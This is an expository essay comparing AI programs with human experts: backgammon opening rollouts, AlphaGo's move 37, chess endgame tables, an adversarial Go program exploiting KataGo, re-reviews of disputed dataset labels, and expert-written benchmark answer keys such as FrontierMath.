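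Some books also supported splitting while slotting was taking over. *Backgammon Openings* (Keith, 2006) quotes a 1969 book that recommends the split with a 2-1 and a 1975 book that praises it with a 4-1. Some players kept slotting afterward. In Keith's sample of online games from 1994 to 2004, played mostly by advanced players and experts, 36% slotted with a 2-1, 20% with a 4-1 and 24% with a 5-1.

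In March 1995, the month Tesauro's article appeared, a surprised reader asked about the claim on an internet forum. Woolsey replied in *Opening Rolls* (1995) that rollouts by three programs had changed opinions, but not equally for all three rolls. He thought the two plays were about equal with a 2-1. He also warned that the programs might undervalue slotting because they were weak at back games, which are more likely for a player whose slot is hit. In a back game, a player who has fallen behind holds points in the opponent's home board and waits for a late hit.

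Some other top players had the same doubt, and they were partly right. Robertie writes that as programs got better at playing back games, all the slotting plays gained in value, and the slot became the preferred move with a 2-1. The table compares the early verdicts with rollouts that Keith published using GNU Backgammon, a later program.

| Opening roll | TD-Gammon, 1992 | Woolsey, 1995 | GNU: slot | GNU: split |
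|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-1 | Split | About equal | +0.0088 | +0.0045 |
| 4-1 | Split | Split clearly better | −0.0063 | +0.0024 |
| 5-1 | Split | Split a bit better | −0.0031 | +0.0056 |

GNU evaluates plays more reliably than the early programs. It did best in a 2007 competition that Chow describes in *Wiggins's Boards, Blots, and Double Shots*, while Jellyfish, one of the three programs behind Woolsey's answer, was decidedly weaker than the others. The Gammon Press' *Split or slot in the Opening* (2021) adds that eXtreme Gammon, an even later program, also rates the slot higher with a 2-1.

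However, the differences are tiny. GNU played out each move 46,656 times, according to *Rollouts of Opening Moves*. By a rough calculation, that many ordinary games would leave a margin of error of about 0.017 points on each comparison, several times the gap for a 2-1. The ranking therefore depends on variance reduction, which estimates how lucky each roll was and subtracts the luck from the result. Robertie calls the slot clearly wrong "by a substantial margin" with a 4-1 and nearly a toss-up with a 5-1. In GNU's rollouts, the gap is 0.0087 points for both.

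The slot is a poor example of a program correcting the experts, because TD-Gammon was probably right about only two of the three rolls, and its rollouts had a known bias against the experts' choice.

An opening roll of 5-2 is a better example. When Robertie surveyed 16 experts in 1984, all 16 brought two checkers down from the midpoint, the stack in the middle of their route home. Books called the alternative, moving one of the rear checkers up two points, a really bad play. GNU rates that alternative 0.0055 points better. Keith concludes that expert opinion had been "dead wrong" for decades. That is a fair description of how experts rated the alternative, but the move they chose was nearly as good.

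### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, by four games to one. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround more territory than their opponent. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, placing a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Shoulder hits are common nearer the edge, but on the fifth line they usually give the opponent too much territory along the edge.

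Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, says in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that professional commentators initially thought AlphaGo's move 37 was a mistake. A participant in the forum discussion *what was so great about move 37* describes the commentators first suspecting a misclick, then not understanding the move and calling it bad, and finally accepting it. *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo the year before, wrote down "Here?!" when he saw the move. He later came to admire it. Others liked the move from early on, so experts never agreed that it was a mistake. The commentators who changed their minds already knew the program was very strong, so their change of mind is weak evidence.

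Accounts of the move often mention odds of one in 10,000. Google explained after the match that this was the chance of a human playing the move, not AlphaGo's chance of winning or a measure of the move's quality. Google gave the same figure for a move by Lee that won him the fourth game.

The number came from a part of AlphaGo that had learned from human games to predict human moves. AlphaGo used these predictions to decide which moves to look at first, then combined them with its estimates of how likely each move was to win. Bailey (2017) reasons in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the estimated value of move 37 must have been very high to outweigh such a low prediction, and that AlphaGo must have learned that value by playing against itself. This explains why the program chose the move, but the estimate could still have been wrong.

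AlphaGo won the game, and Hassabis writes that the stone it placed at move 37 proved decisive about a hundred moves later. But Yoo Changhyuk, a Korean professional, blamed the defeat on mistakes Lee made late in the game under time pressure, in comments that Hassabis published during the match in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016). The blog post *some questions after move 37* (2016) suggests that if AlphaGo was already well ahead, move 37 might have been just one of several winning moves, since the program tried to maximize its probability of winning, not its margin.

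David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, says in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that the move broke every rule players learn as children and is now part of Go knowledge. That shows that players respect the move, but it doesn't prove the move was correct. Backgammon players gave up slotting with a 2-1 on the authority of programs, and later programs brought it back.

Better evidence comes from KataGo, a strong free program that learned Go by playing against itself. KataGo analyzed the game for AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019). It would have made one other exchange of moves first, then played AlphaGo's move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that KataGo's latest versions are probably stronger than AlphaGo Zero, a much improved successor to the program that beat Lee, although the two have never played. The 2019 version was weaker, but it was already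 slightly stronger than ELF OpenGo, an open program based on DeepMind's later methods.

KataGo is not fully independent of AlphaGo, because both learned largely from self-play and could have picked up the same mistaken preference. No one can settle the question by calculation either. Researchers have solved some small Go endgames exactly, and *Analysing KataGo* (2024) tests the program against these solutions, but most of the board was still empty at move 37. The move was very probably good, but it is less clear that it was the best one available at the time, since KataGo would have delayed it.

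### Two bishops against a knight

A chess endgame table lists the correct result of every possible arrangement of a few pieces, assuming best play by both sides. The program that builds it works backward from checkmate and uses no rules of thumb about what makes a position good. It marks a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. It repeats these steps until it can mark no more positions. The remaining positions are draws.

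For more than a century, experts believed that a king and two bishops could not generally beat a king and knight. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defense in which the knight stands near a corner with its king close by, and later writers accepted that a player who reached this position would draw. In 1983 Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, completed a table for the ending, which showed that the bishops generally win, though they may need as many as 66 moves to capture the knight. The player with the bishops can drive the defender out of the Kling and Horwitz position. The defender can sometimes set it up again in another corner, but not indefinitely.

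Thompson's result doesn't depend on the strength of any player, human or machine, or on a sample of games. A programming error could have made it wrong, but other programmers have since built their own tables for the same ending and got the same result.

The table also contradicted the experts without giving them a reason they could easily understand. Players who studied its winning lines had trouble finding a plan in them. Modern chess engines search ahead and estimate who is better, but Press and Golubev (2026) note in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* that an engine's evaluation also shows only which move it rates highest, not the ideas behind the move. They asked 15 titled players to choose between explanations that language models had written, and two players who judged the same pair agreed only 63% of the time. A sensible explanation helps rule out a program error in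 a backgammon rollout, but a complete table is proof even without an explanation.

Thompson's table, however, ignored the tournament rule that lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. In the longest wins, a defender who plays perfectly can therefore still claim a draw. The international chess federation allowed extra moves in some endings for several years, but in 1992 it went back to 50 for all of them. An expert who called one of these positions a draw would have been right about the likely tournament result, even though the position is a win without the 50-move rule.

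### When the program was wrong

In the fourth game of the Seoul match, AlphaGo was doing well until Lee played move 78, which commentators called brilliant. AlphaGo's reply at move 79 was a mistake, and it lost the game. Its estimate of its chances of winning did not fall sharply until around move 87, so for several moves the estimate was too high. In the fifth game, Michael Redmond, an American professional, thought AlphaGo's move 48 looked like a similar mistake. AlphaGo won that game, but Hassabis left open whether the move was an error or a good new idea.

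After a match, Woolsey would have Snowie list his mistakes. He usually believed the program, but he ran a rollout when he was not convinced. *When God is Wrong* (Woolsey, 2001) presents about 20 positions, collected over a few weeks, in which the rollout contradicted Snowie's first evaluation or at least greatly softened it. In one, Snowie rated Woolsey's move 0.089 points worse than its own choice, but the rollout put his move 0.111 points ahead. Woolsey could often see why the program had gone wrong, particularly when the timing of later moves mattered, but some of its errors baffled him.

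Because Woolsey chose these positions for their reversals, they do not show how often he was right. He says that the rollout usually agreed with Snowie, even though he tested only the verdicts he doubted. That suggests the program was right in most of their disagreements, but the rollouts were biased in its favor. Snowie played both sides, so if it misunderstood a position, it would tend to repeat the mistake in the rollout. Woolsey recognized this bias and thought it made the reversals more significant. The rollouts were also small, at 72 trials each, although he estimated that variance reduction made these equivalent to at least 1,000 games.

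Small samples can also mislead, even without bias. Woolsey recalls in GammOnLine (2000) that an early program's rollout of 1,296 games ranked a weak way of playing an opening 4-2 above the obviously strong one. More than 5,000 further games showed the result was a fluke. If he had trusted the first rollout, he would have counted a correct expert opinion as an error.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes an adversary program trained solely to beat KataGo. Human amateurs can easily defeat the adversary, but it exploits a particular weakness in KataGo. In its best-known strategy, it lets KataGo form a ring around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't defend the ring until it is too late, and loses all of it.

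The website *Adversarial policies in Go* includes an analysis of one of the adversary's games by an expert player on the team. By move 9, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90%, and a strong human in its position would also have had a large advantage. The adversary then set a trap that a human would easily have seen, and KataGo failed to avoid it. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, a report on further training of KataGo, lists large-scale fights and unusual shapes among the known weaknesses of modern Go programs.

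These are systematic errors, because the program repeats them whenever the same kind of position arises. A program can make them and still be very strong overall. Lantz's *go lives* describes how Shin Jinseo, a leading Korean professional, beat KataGo by two games to one early in 2026, but he received a two-stone handicap in each game, roughly equal to an extra move. An expert who disagrees with KataGo in an ordinary game is probably wrong, but may well be right if the disagreement is about whether a large ring of stones is safe.

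### Why games settle disputes

The rules of a game determine who has won, so the final position doesn't need an expert's label. A program can also return to the same position and try both disputed moves any number of times. Tesauro considered this ability to simulate everything an important advantage of games over financial trading, where there may be only a fixed amount of historical data to learn from.

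A rollout is reliable only if the program plays both sides competently, as the opening slot showed. Even then, it measures how well a move works for the program, and Woolsey pointed out that a person may do better with a theoretically inferior opening that suits their style. But a better program can repeat the rollout, and sometimes the remaining position is small enough to solve completely. A disputed essay grade or toxicity label can't be checked in either way, because there is no game to play out.

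## Who was right when disputed dataset labels were examined again?

Researchers have had reviewers re-read the disputed items in several datasets. In the most careful of these studies, reviewers found many wrong labels in all four datasets, but in three of them they sided with the original label more often than with the models. Models from 2025 and 2026 have mostly done better in later reviews. However, specialists wrote few of the labels in these studies, so the results are weaker evidence about how models compare with experts than they first appear.

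### Four datasets under blind review

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), Nahum, Calderon and colleagues examined labels for factual consistency, which record whether a short text agrees with a source text. They drew on *TRUE* (2022), a benchmark that combines 11 datasets and converts their labels to yes or no. They sampled 160 items from each of four datasets: MNBM (summaries of news articles), BEGIN (replies in a dialogue), VitaminC (claims to check against Wikipedia) and PAWS (paraphrases).

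Some of the original labels were plainly wrong. In one BEGIN item, the source text describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, but the reply "She is the nominee in 2016" is labeled inconsistent. In the source text of an MNBM item, a 15-year-old drove his drunken friends around on a tractor. The summary has him driving a taxi but is labeled consistent.

The judge was an ensemble of GPT-4 and PaLM 2. Each model answered under four differently worded prompts, and the researchers averaged the probabilities. Two people then re-labeled every item on which the ensemble disagreed with the dataset. They worked separately, with the items in random order and both labels hidden, and afterward discussed the items on which they differed. The paper calls them experts; they were two of its authors and knew the task and its guidelines well.

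| Dataset | Disputes | Label errors found | Disputes the models won | Accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% | −6 ± 10 |
| BEGIN | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% | +8 ± 9 |
| VitaminC | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% | −1 ± 6 |
| PAWS | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% | −10 ± 7 |

The first two columns of figures come from the paper. The other two follow from them, because when a disputed label on a yes-or-no item was found to be wrong, the models were right. The margins are 95% intervals for sampling error.

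The models beat the original labels only on BEGIN, and even there the lead is smaller than its margin of error. The one clear result is the models' loss on PAWS. Over all four datasets they won 84 of 182 disputes, which puts them about 2 points behind the labels, with a margin of 4. (The paper also gives 222 as the number of items the reviewers labeled, which is 40 more than its dispute rates imply.)

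The language models were much more accurate than first reported, but still no more accurate than the annotators. The ensemble agreed with 72% of the original labels and 85% of the corrected ones, while 87% of the original labels were unchanged after the correction. Because only disputed labels were reviewed, the 85% and 87% are probably both a little too high, but the gap between them still holds.

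The corrections also changed the ranking of nine models. DeBERTa-v3, a small model that the researchers had trained on the original labels, fell from second place to eighth, while GPT-4 rose from third to first. DeBERTa had probably learned some of the annotators' mistakes. Among the mislabeled items, the correct answer was "consistent" 58% of the time, but DeBERTa gave it only 36% of the time. However, part of the change comes from the study's design, because the reviewers checked only labels that GPT-4 and PaLM 2 had disputed, not those that DeBERTa had disputed. Every correction therefore favored GPT-4 and PaLM 2.

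### How good were the reviewers and the original annotators?

Before their discussion, the two reviewers agreed on 75.7% of the items. If they were equally accurate and made their mistakes independently, each was right about 86% of the time. After the discussion, they agreed on 93.2%. If their remaining mistakes favored neither side, the true gaps may be somewhat larger than those in the table, whichever side was ahead.

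The more serious worry is that the reviewers weren't fair, since they were testing their own idea, but there is no sign that they favored the models. Even with the labels hidden, they could sometimes have guessed which side the models had taken. Only 10.6% of MNBM's labels are "consistent", which would be about 17 items in a sample of 160, so in at least 46 of the 63 MNBM disputes the models must have accepted a summary that the annotators had rejected. But when the reviewers changed their minds in discussion, 69% of the changes were from "consistent" to "inconsistent", usually because one had spotted a problem the other had missed. On MNBM, a change in that direction would usually have counted against the models.

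The original labels came from several kinds of people:

- **MNBM:** Three annotators judged each summary. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) describes them as fluent English speakers who trained for the task in two pilot studies.
- **BEGIN:** Three annotators, also trained in two pilot studies, decided each label by majority vote.
- **VitaminC:** Most labels came from the way people wrote the claims. A writer would compose a claim that a particular version of a Wikipedia passage supported or contradicted, so the claim had a label from the start. Three annotators later reviewed 2,000 examples.
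- **PAWS:** Software made the sentence pairs by swapping words and by translating sentences into another language and back. Five people then judged each pair.

None of these annotators was a specialist the way a radiologist is, though the task requires careful reading more than specialist knowledge. The study therefore compares models with trained readers and, for VitaminC, partly with labels that came from how the claims were written.

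Care mattered in settling these disputes, and the result would have meant very little if the study's crowd workers had done it. Nahum and colleagues also paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label 400 of the items, with three workers on each. They threw out about half of the submissions for reasons such as copied or meaningless explanations, but the remaining workers still agreed with one another barely more often than chance. When all three called a text consistent, both the original and the corrected label were "inconsistent" 38% of the time.

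The reviewers found errors in both directions. If 58% of the 84 wrong labels should have been "consistent", then 49 texts were wrongly marked inconsistent and 35 wrongly marked consistent. Correcting all of them would change 13% of the labels but raise the share of consistent texts by only about 2 percentage points. The errors may cancel out less within a single dataset than they do across all four.

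### Confident disagreement

People used models to find label errors before large language models existed. Earlier methods, including those behind audits of image datasets in 2020 and 2021, typically trained a model on the dataset and flagged items where it had low confidence in the given label. People then checked those items. Nahum and colleagues instead looked for items where the models were confident in a different label.

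When the ensemble disagreed with the original labels, reviewers agreed with it more often the more confident it was. When its confidence exceeded 95%, it was right in over two thirds of disputes. In the most confident group, its lead over the original labels was statistically significant. GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 3 and Mistral showed the same trend when tested separately, though it was weaker for Mistral.

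The ensemble's confidence also helped with training data, where nobody had checked the labels. The researchers switched the labels that the ensemble confidently disputed, then trained a small classifier on the changed data. Its performance improved by up to 4%, while switching randomly chosen labels did not help. This suggests that most of the confident disputes were real errors, although the test set's labels had been corrected only where the ensemble disagreed with them.

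An evaluator with time to check only 50 labels should therefore start with the disputes in which the models were most confident. But the evaluator should not use those disputes to compare the models with the annotators, because the models were right in only 46% of all disputes.

### Arguments about the minimum wage

*A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification* (Pietroń, Gampel and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a different task. Models classified sentences from online debates as arguments for a position, arguments against it, or not arguments. Seven Mechanical Turk workers had labeled each sentence. The researchers re-examined the disputes in a sample of 200 sentences about the minimum wage.

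OpenAI's o3-mini disagreed with the annotators on 35 sentences. It was right about 10, the annotators were right about 21, and both were wrong about 4. GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators on 31 sentences. It was right about 13, the annotators were right about 17, and both were wrong about one. Overall, o3-mini was 5.5 percentage points less accurate than the annotators, and GPT-4o was 2 points less accurate. Each figure has a margin of error of about 5 points, so GPT-4o may have been as accurate as the annotators.

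Pietroń and colleagues call this a preliminary investigation, and they do not mention hiding the labels from whoever reviewed the sentences. Counting the annotators' errors in the models' favor would raise GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.5% to 91%, but they decline to claim the higher figure because they had not checked the sentences on which the models and annotators agreed.

GPT-4o was judged right more often than o3-mini, largely because it answered "no argument" more readily. Many of the sentences came from someone's argument but did not clearly support either side out of context, and the annotators had often picked a side anyway.

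### Newer models

More recent models have done better in such reviews. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked summaries from two datasets, QAGS-C and SummEval, for made-up statements. When the two models agreed with each other but not with the dataset, the reviewers sided with the models on 15 of 21 summaries in QAGS-C and 55 of 63 in SummEval.

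On QAGS-C, Gemini was judged right in 21 of its 29 disagreements with the labels, which makes it 5.5 percentage points more accurate than the labels. GPT-5 Mini was judged right in 16 of 33, so it was about as accurate as the labels.

SummEval is especially relevant because its labels come from experts. Three of them scored each summary from 1 to 5 for consistency, and *TRUE* counts a summary as consistent only if all three gave it a 5. In 34 of the reviewed disputes, both models flagged a made-up statement in a summary that all three experts had scored 5, and the reviewers agreed with the models every time. The models had to quote the words they flagged, so a reader could check them against the article.

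This was the one review in which the reviewers saw the models' reasons and the models had votes, so the result is not the strong evidence that a blind review would have given. The reviewers also applied their own definitions of hallucination and chose "hallucinated" in 73% of the SummEval disputes, so they may just have been stricter than the experts. Disputes were resolved in the models' favor far more often here than in the study by Nahum and colleagues, perhaps because the models were better, the blinding was weaker, or both.

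The review in *JEV-as-a-Judge* was blind and tested a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. Part of it used 240 answers from HaluEval, a dataset in which each question comes with a correct answer and a hallucinated one. GPT-6 judged whether a supplied passage supported each answer, and it disagreed with the label on 32 of them, for a score of 86.7%. After a human annotator reviewed the disputes, only 4 of the 32 still counted as errors, and GPT-6's score rose to 98.3%.

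The review replaced 28 labels, all of which GPT-6 had disputed. So 88.3% of the original labels were right, and GPT-6 was 10 percentage points more accurate than they were, the largest lead for a model in any of these reviews. But HaluEval labels each answer by whether it was the question's correct answer or its hallucinated one, so this was not a comparison with experts. Some of the "hallucinated" answers were the correct answer in other words.

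Nearly all the wrong labels found in HaluEval erred in the same direction. GPT-6 and JEV, a cheaper judge in the same study, both disagreed with the label on 26 of the 240 answers, and the human sided with them on 24. In 23 of those 24, the dataset had labeled an answer hallucinated although the passage supported it. Half of the 240 answers are correct by design, but after the corrections the share is close to 60%. HaluEval has about as many wrong labels as the four datasets above, but they shift the average much more because they don't cancel out.

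The annotator also checked 20 labels from the study's three benchmarks that both judges had agreed with, confirming 18 and leaving two undecided. Finding no errors is reassuring, but with a sample of only 20, the error rate among agreed labels could still be as high as about 14%. The annotator belonged to the research team, and one of the paper's authors made the final decision on 39 of the 183 items reviewed.

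### Radiology reports, read again

Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026) studied CT-RATE, a large public collection of chest scans, in *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*. Each scan has a radiologist's report and labels for 18 abnormalities, such as a hiatal hernia. GPT-5.4 read 24,434 reports and produced its own labels, which matched 96.4% of the existing ones.

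A radiology fellow then reviewed 100 of the disputes, and a board-certified radiologist checked the decisions. The reviewers supported GPT-5.4 in 72 cases, the existing label in 25, and both in three. The researchers had picked equal numbers of disputes where GPT-5.4 added an abnormality and where it removed one, so these figures do not directly measure the difference in accuracy between GPT-5.4 and the existing labels.

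For an overall comparison, the radiologists labeled 100 randomly chosen reports from scratch, including everything on which GPT-5.4 and the dataset agreed. Few of the other studies did this. The existing labels had an F1 score of 93.8%, GPT-5.4 scored 95.1%, and a majority vote of three models scored 96.0%. F1 combines the share of real abnormalities that were labeled with the share of positive labels that were correct. GPT-5.4 therefore scored only slightly higher than the existing labels in this sample, although it was judged right in nearly three quarters of the reviewed disputes.

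The radiologists reread the reports, not the scans. If the original radiologist had missed a tumor, the report would not mention it, and both the label and GPT-5.4's answer would be counted as correct without it. The study therefore shows that GPT-5.4 was better at turning a radiologist's words into labels, not that it was better than a radiologist at finding disease.

*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* similarly found that recomputed labels matched physicians' answers better than the original labels did, though only on items already flagged as doubtful.

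Studies of labels made by specialists often don't re-examine the disputed ones. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,000 items from finance, law and biomedicine, all labeled by expert consensus. Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the experts on 68.7% of them. They conclude that there is a notable gap between models and human experts. But they counted all 313 disagreements as Gemini's mistakes, so their results don't show how many of those items Gemini labeled correctly.

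### Guessing a politician's party

In all of these reviews, people decided who was right. Törnberg (2023), in *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages*, avoided this by asking GPT-4, experts and crowd workers to identify US politicians' parties from their tweets. A politician's party is public knowledge, so Törnberg could check the answers without relying on anyone's reading of the tweets.

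GPT-4 did better than both groups of people. A later version, *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers* (Törnberg, 2024), extended the comparison to other countries and languages, and GPT-4 was more accurate than the human coders in all of them. In the United States it was right 93.4% of the time. Its reliability, a measure of consistency, was 0.982, where 1 is perfect agreement. Törnberg found that it could interpret unspoken references and use background knowledge, which people had thought of as distinctly human skills.

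This is the best evidence here that a model can be more accurate than expert coders, because it doesn't rely on a third party to settle disagreements and it includes the tweets everyone agreed on as well as the disputed ones.

But guessing someone's party is an unusual labeling task, because the right answer is a fact about the author and the tweet may contain no sign of it. A Democrat and a Republican can post the same holiday greeting, so someone who understands the tweet perfectly can still guess wrong. A model trained on a lot of text about American politicians has an advantage that has little to do with understanding the tweet, and it may have seen some of the tweets in training. Researchers more often want to know what a message says, such as whether it is hostile or which policy it supports, and GPT-4's success at guessing parties doesn't show that it would beat experts at that.

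### Errors and legitimate differences

Sometimes neither side of a dispute is wrong. Pietroń and colleagues cite a sentence stating that decommissioning a nuclear plant costs between $300 million and $5.6 billion. The annotators labeled it an argument against nuclear energy. GPT-4 and Llama sometimes answered that it was not an argument, because it only stated a fact. The researchers count this as the models' error, but whether it is one depends on the definition of an argument. They recommend that dataset makers publish their rules for such borderline cases.

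The label in the Clinton example, by contrast, is wrong under any reasonable definition of consistency, as anyone who reads the two sentences can see.

A review can separate the two kinds of dispute only if the reviewers are allowed to say that both answers are acceptable. *JEV-as-a-Judge* allowed this, and it made a large difference on JudgeBench, a benchmark on which judges choose the better of two answers. GPT-6 disagreed with 24 of the 350 labels. The human reviewers backed GPT-6 on 2 of the 24 and the label on 5, and left the other 17 undecided. If they had been forced to choose, those 17 decisions would have determined whether they backed GPT-6 or the labels more often.

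Nahum and colleagues let their reviewers mark an item anywhere between consistent and inconsistent, but the final label had to be one or the other. The reviewers agreed completely on nearly all items, and the researchers suggest that the few exceptions may reflect real differences in interpretation. But two people can also persuade each other to agree about an ambiguous sentence, so some of the 84 label errors may be matters of interpretation too.

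In radiology reports, which label is right can depend heavily on how a condition is defined. The CT-RATE dataset has a label for lymphadenopathy, or enlarged lymph nodes, and GPT-5.4 agreed with it in only 79.4% of reports, the lowest rate of any category. When radiologists separately reviewed 100 of these disputes, they supported GPT-5.4 in 91, the existing label in 8 and both in one. This was the model's highest win rate in any category, but lymphadenopathy also had the least clear definition. Yamagishi and colleagues found that many of the disputes arose because the link between the reports' wording and the label was unclear. Some reports only mentioned small lymph nodes, which the existing label counted as lymphadenopathy but GPT-5.4 and the radiologists did not. The researchers recommend explicit criteria for distinguishing a mention of lymph nodes from a significant enlargement.

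The same problem appeared earlier in image datasets. Audits of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, found that many pictures showed several objects but had only one label. A model that answered "desk" when the label was "laptop" might be correct if the photograph showed both.

Rewriting the labeling instructions and checking whether disputes go away can show whether the instructions caused them. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) tries this with codebooks, the written rules annotators follow. Human coders fill gaps in a codebook with training, discussion and unwritten habits, while a model mostly has only the text. The researchers found the categories that a model and the human labels most often confused, had people work out why, and rewrote the rules for those categories. In both applications, the new rules reduced the errors they were meant to fix. Some changes helped several models,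 while others helped only one. If a clearer rule ends a dispute, the model may already have been capable of the task, and the human label may have been right under an unwritten rule.

*Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) describes such a missing rule for labeling evaluative language (words that express an attitude). The guidelines needed to state whether annotators should mark attitudes that a writer expresses openly, attitudes that a writer only implies, or both.

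Different kinds of dispute may also need different reviewers. *Beyond Majority Vote* distinguishes between annotators who miss information, those who choose the wrong label, and those who simply disagree with others. For medical answers, it uses both medical experts, who apply their professional judgment, and fact-checkers, who compare the text with authoritative published sources. A published source can settle whether a stated dose is correct, but may not settle whether an omission is serious enough to count as an error.

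Calling an item ambiguous is itself a judgment. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) re-annotates two datasets that pair English sentences with translations into formal logic, and it reports ambiguous sentences separately from errors. The annotators did not see the answers of the models the study later evaluated, so those answers could not influence them. But the researchers note that there is no standard test for ambiguity and that other criteria might be just as defensible. A stricter test would move some items from one group to the other, which would change how often a review finds the model right.

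## What happened when models contradicted answer keys written by experts?

Experts wrote the answer keys for some of the hardest tests of mathematics and science, whereas they wrote few of the labels in the re-annotated text datasets. Since 2025, auditors have found errors in a large share of the questions in these tests, in one case far more than the benchmark's makers had estimated. Most of the questions have a definite answer, so a calculation, a published source or a run of the code can often settle who was right. It is harder to tell from the audits how often a model had been right, because some of the errors were in the questions rather than the answers.

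### The FrontierMath revision

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress. More than 60 mathematicians helped build it, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026). Of the original 350 problems, 300 were in Tiers 1–3, which ranged from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and 50 were research-level problems in Tier 4. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. A model submits a short program that returns a number or another mathematical object, which Epoch AI's code checks.

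A reviewer has to solve such a problem again to check it properly, which limits how many anyone can check. The reference site systems-analysis.ru reports that mathematicians reviewed the problems blind, and that a second review of 35 problems found two wrong answers and six missing assumptions. Digital Applied says the early estimate was that about one problem in 20 needed correction. Epoch AI's own estimate was 7%, as it recalls in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. Both figures are close to the 6% of problems (2 of 35) that had wrong answers in the second review. If the missing assumptions had also counted, and all eight faults were in different problems, the estimate would have been 23%, and with so small a sample the true rate could have been nearly 40%.

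On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid, but held back new scores until people had reviewed the problems thoroughly. A month later it released version 2.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
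| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

A third of 350 is about 117, and the final count was 147, so the list of faulty problems grew by about 30 or more after the May notice. The human review therefore did more than remove false alarms. Epoch AI did not explain in its announcements how the reviewers worked, or whether they saw the AI's objection before they tried the problem themselves. This omission matters less here than it would for a label on a piece of text, because anyone can check a counterexample.

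### What happened to the scores

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which announced the new version of FrontierMath, reports that scores rose across the board and rankings stayed similar. It does not give any model's score on both versions. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4 of the old version, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% and 88% on the new version. Because these are different models, the increase reflects both a stronger model and a better benchmark.

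Digital Applied, a consultancy, compares GPT-5.5's scores on the old and new versions of Tier 4. It reports about 35% on the old version and 72.5% on the new one, taking the second figure from an independent leaderboard, and attributes most of the rise to the corrections. Epoch AI keeps two Tier 4 problems public and scores models on the rest, so the percentages correspond to about 17 of 48 problems solved before and about 30 of 41 after. That is about 13 more, and Epoch AI corrected only 12 problems in Tier 4. The corrections could explain nearly all of the rise only if GPT-5.5 had failed all 12 in their old form and solved all 12 in their new form. Differences between the two runs probably account for some of the rise.

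Still, a faulty benchmark can greatly understate a model's ability. If no model could get credit for any of the faulty problems in Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% score would mean it solved about 87% of the sound ones. That assumption is extreme, since a model can sometimes guess the intended meaning of a badly worded problem.

### When was the model right?

Epoch AI's early 7% estimate covered errors in the answer key, the grading code and the wording of the problems. A disagreement between a model and an expert means something different in each case.

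When an expert's reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses a mark. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues give an example in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (2026), a study of Olympiad mathematics. The problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n such that mn − 1 divides m² + n². The answer key lists four pairs, none containing a number larger than 3. But 9 and 2 also work, because 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 and 9² + 2² = 85, which is 5 × 17. GPT-5 had given a general condition that includes this pair and all the others.

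Faulty grading code can also mark a model's correct answer wrong, even if the expert's mathematics is right. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a smaller update prompted by such a fault. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that its grader had been rejecting correct answers to one Tier 4 problem. It regraded the old answers, and GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort each gained a problem, worth about 2 percentage points.

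When the problem itself is misstated, there may be no right answer for the model to give. The same update corrected the wording of a second Tier 4 problem. Epoch AI could not regrade the old answers because the models had been answering a different question, so it ran the stronger models again on the new wording. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at high effort solved the corrected problem, which does not show that their earlier answers were right.

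Epoch AI also found an error in the statement of a public sample problem, PLD1, and noticed that several models had been correctly solving the problem as written, with the answer 281,718,171,540. The mathematician who wrote it may have been equally right about the problem they meant to pose, so the case shows careless writing rather than weaker mathematics.

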